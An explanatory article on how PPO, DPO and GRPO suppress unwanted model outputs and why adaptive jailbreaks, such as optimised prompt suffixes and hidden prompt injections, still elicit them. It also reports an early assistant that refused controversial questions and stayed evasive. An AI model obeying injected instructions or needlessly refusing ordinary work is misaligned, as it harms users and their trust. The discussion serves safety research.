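# Training language models not to produce unwanted outputs: preference optimisation and its robustness to adaptive attacks

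## What does it mean to train a model not to say something?

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model to favour answers that people, or another model, rated better over answers they rated worse. Developers use it to make chatbots more helpful and to stop them from producing certain outputs, such as abuse or instructions for a crime. The two best-known methods are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the model using a score for each answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it directly on pairs of rated answers. With either method, a model can learn to almost never produce the unwanted outputs on prompts like those in its training set. But attackers have kept finding other prompts that bring these outputs back, partly because of what a language model computes.

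### Next-token probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

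At each step the network gives every token $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) and *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) both treat this as a drawback. Suppose training lowers one token's score by 10 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The odds of that token fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. But its score depends on all the text before it, so a different prompt can raise the score again.

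Many systems, however, remove unlikely tokens before sampling one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. A word can then have zero probability at a given step. But which tokens are removed depends on the prompt, so a prompt that makes the word likely enough to be kept can still produce it.

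Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how rare unwanted answers become in practice. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five open models fine-tuned for safety. When Llama-3.1-8B produced one answer per request, taking the most probable token at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic classifier judged the answers, and over 10,000 samples even a tiny false-positive rate would wrongly count some as harmful, so the second figure for each model may be too high. Still, low but seldom zero probabilities are what one would expect from softmax.

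Even a small chance of a harmful answer matters when a model handles many queries. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance per query means one harmful answer a day on average. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### From web text to preference pairs

In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to the actual next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. They minimise $-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is larger when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. This sum does not measure whether the text is kind or vicious. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) start *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* from the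 observation that predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a model behaves after pretraining alone. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about governors, gambling law and the calendar.

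Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but the text is now a chosen set of requests with good answers. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it like a web page. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Each example raises the probability of one answer. Other answers become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one, so the training doesn't target any particular bad answer.

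Preference data consists of pairs, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, use the harmless example of asking what colour you get when you mix red and blue. One answer is that you get purple, and another is that you get a colour intermediate between the two. Most people would prefer the first, but a developer who wants a model that never uses the word "purple" marks the second as preferred. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the intended effect of training on many such comparisons as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of dispreferred ones.

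A single preference pair is consistent with several rules. A preference for "intermediate between the two" fits a ban on one word, a ban on all colour names, or a general taste for vagueness equally well. Only the whole collection of pairs can narrow down the possibilities, and it may not narrow them down to the rule the developer had in mind.

### Defining the unwanted outputs and enforcing the definition

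Kim and colleagues split a defence into two stages. The definition stage settles which outputs count as unwanted. The set $\mathcal{D}^*$ contains the outputs that people do not want, and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ contains those that the developer's rule, classifier or preference data picks out. The enforcement stage keeps the system from producing outputs in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. Unwanted outputs can get through if $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ omits part of $\mathcal{D}^*$ or if some prompt still elicits an output in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, however well the other stage works.

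Several jailbreak evaluations defined unsafe answers badly, counting any answer as unsafe unless it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". That rule classes an apology followed by full compliance as safe and a string of nonsense as unsafe. Trained classifiers also make errors. HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful requests, comes with a classifier for harmful answers. When Kim and colleagues used this classifier to filter Llama-2-chat's answers to SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension test, it rejected 64.3% of them, and the model's F1 score (overlap with the correct answers) fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

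To isolate failures of enforcement, the same researchers needed a definition with no gaps, so they counted an output as unwanted if and only if it contained the word "purple". Fine-tuned models that avoided the word on ordinary questions produced it again when the researchers added text optimised to elicit it. Fine-tuning uses particular prompts, and an attacker can search for very different ones to which the training has not carried over. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation.

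The split is less clean than the notation makes it look, as Kim and colleagues concede. If the definition exists only as preference data, there is no separate list to inspect. When the model fails on a new prompt, it can be hard to tell whether the data never covered such an output or covered it but the training failed to generalise. Their set-up also treats an output as bad whatever the prompt, while many real rules depend on who is asking and why.

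Enforcement can act in three places:

- On the input. A developer can screen prompts for signs of an attack, paraphrase them to break up suspicious text, or add instructions and worked examples of refusal.
- In the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO all belong here.
- On the output. A filter can block an unwanted answer, or the system can draw new answers until one passes.

Output filters have the advantage that they can enforce $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ exactly. Kim and colleagues took the toxicity part of DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark on which five models had scored between 32.0% and 92.1% toxic, and filtered the answers with the benchmark's own toxicity scorer. All five models' scores fell to zero because the same program filtered and scored the answers. This is a real weakness in a benchmark, since a developer can get a perfect score without improving the definition at all. Filters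 also slow the system down, because drawing new answers takes extra computation, and redrawing does not suit services that show the text as the model generates it.

### Kinds of attack and levels of access

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Chatbots usually avoid unwanted outputs by refusing, but they can also answer the question and leave out the unwanted word, as in the colour example.

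A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user obtains an output that the developer trained the model to withhold. A prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which someone else hides an instruction in data the model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows it instead of the user's instruction. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers mostly use jailbreaks to obtain content harmful to the public, and injections to target a particular person's files, messages or private data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and explains that the problem arises because developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, and current models enforce no security boundary between the two.

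Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, they have the weights and internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and see what comes back. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between black-box attackers who also get the scores or probabilities of the tokens and those who get only the finished text. Kim and colleagues argue that white-box tests are relevant even to commercial models whose weights most users will never have, because attacks optimised on one model often work on others, including attacks that researchers developed on open models and then used against ChatGPT.

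A static attack is fixed before the defence exists, or reused without change. An adaptive attack is designed or re-optimised against the particular defence under test. A common practice between the two is to run a stock attack algorithm on the defended model with a small budget, without considering how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as adaptive. In their view, the attacker should know the defence's design and have plenty of computing power, because the test is meant to measure the defence, not the limits of the attacker's resources. By this standard, a defence fails if an attacker can break it with a day's computing on a cluster of commodity processors.

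### The average prompt and the worst prompt

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to prompt $x$ is in the unwanted set. An in-distribution test draws prompts from the training source $P$, so it estimates the average, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)]$. An attacker searches for a prompt that attains the maximum, $\max_x f(x)$.

These two probabilities can differ by almost 1. If a model passes 300 test prompts from some source without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on prompts from that source is below about 1%. This result puts no limit on $f$ for a prompt that the source would practically never produce, such as a question followed by a long run of optimised gibberish. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{90}$ different strings of just 20 tokens, so there can be a huge number of such prompts.

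Whether the average or the maximum of $f$ matters more depends on the threat. For a chatbot that should not insult customers by accident, the average over real traffic is a sensible measure. For a model that could help with a serious crime, the average is close to irrelevant because the criminal picks the prompt, and an attacker who can retry easily does not even need $f$ to be near one. Nobody can compute the maximum. A successful attack only gives a lower bound on it, and a better attack may exist even if every attack tried so far has failed.

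### History: harmlessness training from 2022 to 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from which today's preference optimisation grew, is older than ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it widely known. Lambert traces the modern form to a 2017 project on Atari games and its use on language models to 2019. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT. Contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO then trained the language model against that reward on another 31,000 prompts. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, although the project included no separate training for harmlessness.

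For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to try to provoke the model and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two answers. A separate set of comparisons covered helpfulness. The two goals conflicted so strongly that preference models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, though training on a mixture of both worked. The researchers also suspected that always choosing the more harmful answer explored bad behaviour well but taught good behaviour poorly.

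One symptom was that the assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements, guided by about ten written principles, and aimed for an assistant that explains its objections. This moved part of the definition of harmlessness from tens of thousands of labels to a list that anyone can read, although a model still had to interpret it.

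DPO followed in May 2023 and, according to Lambert, dominated openly published training recipes through 2024. Meanwhile, developers changed which outputs they rewarded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on the training OpenAI used for GPT-5, describes a shift from judging the user's intent to grading the output. The reward falls with the severity of unsafe content and rises with helpfulness, so a partial answer can earn a higher reward than a flat refusal.

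By September 2026, trained refusal was one of several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals backed by classifiers and by later detection of misuse. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% is an average over attacks that OpenAI chose, and the model on its own still let through about one request in twelve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks.

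## How do PPO and DPO make an output less likely?

PPO and DPO are two ways of solving the same optimisation problem, which is to give high-scoring answers more probability without changing the model too much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this problem. Training should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big]$$

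Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is higher for better answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model taken before preference training, usually just after supervised fine-tuning.

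The second term is the KL penalty, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its strength. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers the reference model rarely gives. Developers include it because the reward often comes from another trained model, whose scores are only reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on. The penalty also keeps answers varied. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the single answer with the highest reward.

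### The optimum

Suppose we could choose the probability of every answer to a prompt freely. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, gives a proper distribution:

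$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to minimise is then $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. Only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. Each answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change $\pi^*$, because the rescaling cancels it.

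### A worked example with one unwanted word

Take a prompt for which the reference model's answer contains an unwanted word with probability 0.9. Answers with the word get reward 0 and answers without it get reward 5. All answers of the same kind have the same reward, so we can add up their probabilities and treat the two kinds as two outcomes. At the optimum, the probability of the word is

$$p^*=\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\,e^{5/\beta}}$$

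| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of the word fall, $e^{5/\beta}$ | Probability of the word at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 63% |
| 1 | 148 | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | $5\times10^{21}$ | about $10^{-21}$ |

The probability never reaches zero. With $\beta=1$, removing the last 5.7% would add 0.29 to the expected reward but raise the KL divergence by 0.34, from 1.96 to 2.30, which would make the objective worse. The same holds for any finite reward and any positive $\beta$, because near zero, a small increase in probability reduces the KL penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward.

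The factor in the middle column doesn't depend on the reference probability. If another prompt led the reference model to use the word with probability 99.99%, the optimal model for $\beta=1$ would still use it with probability 98.5%, even if developers trained on that prompt with the same rewards. The same penalty can therefore nearly remove a word from the answers to one prompt and leave it almost certain in the answers to another.

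With $\beta=0.1$, the word would practically never appear in answers to the original prompt. But the formula assumes that every probability can be chosen freely. A real network uses one set of weights for all prompts and is trained for a limited number of steps, so it may not get anywhere near $10^{-21}$.

### The reward model

The example simply assumed its rewards. In practice developers often have only comparisons between answers, and they need a rule that links comparisons to scores. A popular choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the dispreferred one, the model assumes that

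$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, raters choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and with the gap of 5 in the example, they choose it 99.3% of the time.

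The reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of token scores. Developers train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the answers of a model with 175 billion. A larger reward model would have needed more computing power, and its training could be unstable.

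Some preferences can't be represented by any set of scores. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that using a larger model can't fix this. If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores reproduce their choices. Even when the ranking is consistent, the percentages have to fit together. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair has a score gap of about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so A has to beat C 88% of the time. A ban on one word avoids the problem because the rule can be represented by a single score for whether the word appears. A policy that weighs harm against usefulness might be harder to represent with scores.

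### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, in which a program tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In a language model, each action is the choice of a token. Developers use reinforcement learning because the model draws discrete tokens at random, and they cannot differentiate the reward through that draw.

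One round of PPO goes as follows:

1. The current model, with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$, answers a batch of training prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. For each token $y_t$, the program also subtracts the KL penalty $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.
3. A further network, the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come after the text so far. In the simplest version, the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of a token is the reward that actually followed minus this prediction.
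4. The optimiser goes over the batch several times, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one.

The next round starts with new answers from the updated model.

Going over the same answers several times is efficient but risky, because the model may move far from the one that produced them. PPO therefore uses the ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

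in a clipped objective, which the optimiser maximises:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token has a negative advantage, lowering its probability by more than 20% within the round does not improve the objective further. If an update makes the token more likely instead, the clipping has no effect and the objective keeps getting worse, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

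Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same method without any limit averaged −0.39. Robotics is very different from language, but overly large updates are a risk in both.

Clipping restrains how far the model moves within one round, but small changes over many rounds can still add up to a large one. Only the KL penalty discourages this drift, because it always compares the model with the same frozen reference.

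In the example, the expected reward starts at $0.1\times5=0.5$. An answer with the unwanted word earns 0, which is 0.5 less than expected, and an answer without it earns 5, which is 4.5 more. The updates therefore make answers with the word rarer. As the model departs from the reference, the KL term begins to offset the rewards. With $\beta=1$, once the probability of the word has fallen to 5.7%, an answer with the word scores $0+2.76=2.76$ and an answer without it scores $5-2.24=2.76$. Neither kind has an advantage, so the probabilities stop changing at the optimum given by the formula.

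### DPO

PPO requires a reward model, a value model and a steady supply of fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for the optimum makes all three unnecessary. Taking its logarithm and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, with the model in training put in place of the unknown optimum, is the reward margin:

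$$m_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this margin in place of the reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

So the language model serves as its own reward model, and developers can train it like an ordinary classifier that predicts which of two answers people prefer. In refusal training, $x$ might be a harmful request, $y_w$ a refusal and $y_l$ an answer that complies.

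The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,(g_w-g_l)\big]$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the dispreferred answer. The optimiser moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. The first term in the inner brackets pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the second pushes the dispreferred answer's down, but together they can make both answers less likely, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

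The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the weight on the pair, and it equals the probability that the model, treated as a reward model, assigns to the wrong order. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. At a margin of 2 the weight is 0.12, and at a margin of 5 it is 0.007. The weight shrinks as the margin grows because the loss measures how well the model predicts the preference, so there is little loss left to reduce on a pair that the model already orders correctly with high confidence.

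With a smaller $\beta$, the probabilities change more before the weight fades. For a margin of 5, the odds between the two answers have to change by a factor of $e^{5}$ when $\beta=1$ and $e^{50}$ when $\beta=0.1$, as in the worked example.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, regard the fading weight as a flaw in refusal training. Once a refusal has gained somewhat more probability than the harmful answer, DPO almost stops making the refusal more likely, even if it is still not likely enough. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight from DPO could make the model degenerate. These findings are compatible because Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight from both answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues propose a constant push towards the refusal and keep a fading one against the harmful answer.

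A model can also have a positive margin and still usually give the rejected answer. Wills and colleagues explain that DPO compares each probability with the reference model's. If training lowers the unwanted word's probability from 90% to 80%, the odds have moved in the right direction and the pair counts as correctly ordered, even though the model still uses the word in four answers out of five.

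For DPO, the rule that the optimal probability never reaches zero has an exception when raters always prefer one answer to another. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the Bradley-Terry model can match such preferences only with an infinite reward gap, which makes the optimal probability of the dispreferred answer zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Preferences are this consistent when labels follow a fixed rule, such as a ban on one word. They can also appear unanimous by chance in a small sample. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

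In such cases no finite margin minimises the loss. The weight keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the remaining probability depends on when developers stop training, and $\beta$ no longer sets a lower limit on it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects PPO less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

### GRPO and current practice

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on maths problems. It drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the language model itself. Instead, the current model gives a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

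$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In basic GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because GRPO computes advantages only by comparing answers within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt and a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.04.

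If 58 of 64 answers in the worked example contain the unwanted word, each of them gets an advantage of −0.32 and each of the other six gets 3.1. A reward of 50 instead of 5 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The formula for the optimum therefore doesn't carry over unchanged. If all 64 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Once only 1% of answers to a prompt contain the word, about 53% of groups have no instance of it, so the training signal runs out well before the model stops producing the word.

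*A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) calls DPO a de facto standard. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and reports that GRPO is widely used for the reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) documents the use of GRPO in a leading open model.

Recent projects set up this training in different ways. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research assistant with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, using two language models to judge the answers. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based checker for maths and leaves out the KL penalty. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO side by side, with $\beta=0.1$ for DPO. DPO took an estimated 32.6 hours on one GPU, compared with 11 for supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO needed four GPUs. These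 projects are evidence of which algorithms are popular, but they don't show which one best suppresses harmful answers.

### The model's own answers or a fixed set of pairs

PPO and GRPO generate fresh answers throughout training. DPO generates none, which saves a lot of work (*Large Language Models*, 2026). This difference has two opposite effects on suppressing an output.

If training removes one form of abuse and the model drifts towards another, PPO samples the new form among the model's own answers, and the reward model can give it a low score. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which contains the new form only if somebody thought to include it. Zhao and colleagues add that a DPO update can make answers outside the pairs more likely.

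PPO can only learn from answers that the model gives. If the model answered each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts once, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would most likely never appear. In DPO, a developer can write such an answer and mark it as dispreferred. However, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO's implicit rewards are poorly calibrated for answers that the reference model is very unlikely to give.

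The experiments do not show which effect is larger. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on correct answers only. Early in training, using answers from the current model worked about as well as using answers from the initial model, and later it worked clearly better. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, it preferred DPO's summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. These tests used small models and measured performance on maths and summarisation, but did not measure whether a model kept avoiding an unwanted output.

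Developers can also mix the approaches. Razin and colleagues note that the pairs for DPO may come from the model itself, with people or another model labelling them. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons from models already trained with PPO.

### Prompts outside the training set

PPO samples new answers, but only to prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, so the new answers don't help with prompts outside it. The prompts in DPO's pairs also come from $\mathcal{D}$. The proof by Rafailov and colleagues therefore gives the optimum only for prompts in $\mathcal{D}$.

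PPO and DPO each give the same score to two models that behave identically on every training prompt, even if one of them uses the unwanted word in reply to every other prompt. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is also averaged over the training prompts and so doesn't keep the model close to the reference on other prompts. In a related criticism, Wang and colleagues argue that DPO minimises the average loss on its data without addressing worst-case inputs.

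Real models are less extreme than the second one because all prompts share the same weights. An update that makes a refusal more likely for one request usually affects similar requests too. How far this effect spreads depends on the network and the data, and neither loss contains a term that measures it. In the PPO and DPO models trained to avoid "purple", it did not extend to optimised prompts.

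## What can go wrong when training pushes an output down?

Training can also go wrong on the prompts it uses. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when one answer loses probability, others gain it. The DPO loss compares only the two answers in a pair, so it doesn't depend on which other answers gain.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a particular refusal 10% of the time and with a particular harmful answer 50% of the time. After training, the refusal has a probability of 1% and the harmful answer 0.01%. The odds of the refusal relative to the harmful answer have risen by a factor of 500, so with $\beta=1$ the reward margin is 6.2 and the loss on this pair is close to zero. But the refusal is now a tenth as likely as before, and answers outside the pair hold 99% of the probability. This does no harm if most of those answers are refusals worded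 differently, but the training has backfired if most of them comply with the request in other ways.

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss improves during training but the average log probability of the preferred answers falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

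### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had attributed the phenomenon to factors such as limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the preceding supervised fine-tuning, so Razin and colleagues removed most of these. They gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed, using single-token answers. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

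| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token, from the start to its lowest point | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
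| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The preferred token lost probability in every run. When the two tokens in the pair had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to words that mean the opposite. Results were similar without the supervised fine-tuning, and when DPO was replaced with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that, according to *Suan* (2026), keeps the reward margin from growing without limit.

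The explanation lies in how a model computes its token scores. The network turns the text so far into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, the hidden embedding, and each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $\mathbf{W}_z$ of its own, the unembedding. The token's raw score is the inner product $\langle\mathbf{W}_z,\mathbf{h}\rangle$. If $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the dispreferred one, the quickest way to widen the gap between their scores is to move $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y^+}-\mathbf{W}_{y^-}$. But all tokens share $\mathbf{h}$, so this also changes the score of every other token $z$, in proportion to

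$$\langle\mathbf{W}_z,\ \mathbf{W}_{y^+}-\mathbf{W}_{y^-}\rangle$$

A toy model with three words shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" its most likely answer. Each word's vector is a single number representing how affirmative the word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The training moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $-1-(-2)=1$, which is the affirmative direction. If $\mathbf{h}$ moves by 2, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 4. Starting probabilities of 5%, 85% and 10% then become 76% for "Yes", 24% for "No" and 0.4% for "Never". The answer changes to "Yes" even though the training did what it was meant to do and widened the margin of "No" over "Never".

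Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too. For that case, Razin and colleagues prove that the log probability of the preferred token falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle\mathbf{W}_{y^+},\mathbf{W}_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle\mathbf{W}_z,\ \mathbf{W}_{y^+}-\mathbf{W}_{y^-}\rangle$$

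The first term is large when the two tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when the model already assigns high probability to other tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the update. Words with similar meanings often have similar vectors, so subtracting one word's vector from a near-synonym's can cancel most of the shared meaning and leave a direction that has little to do with the preferred word.

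### Longer answers and the CHES score

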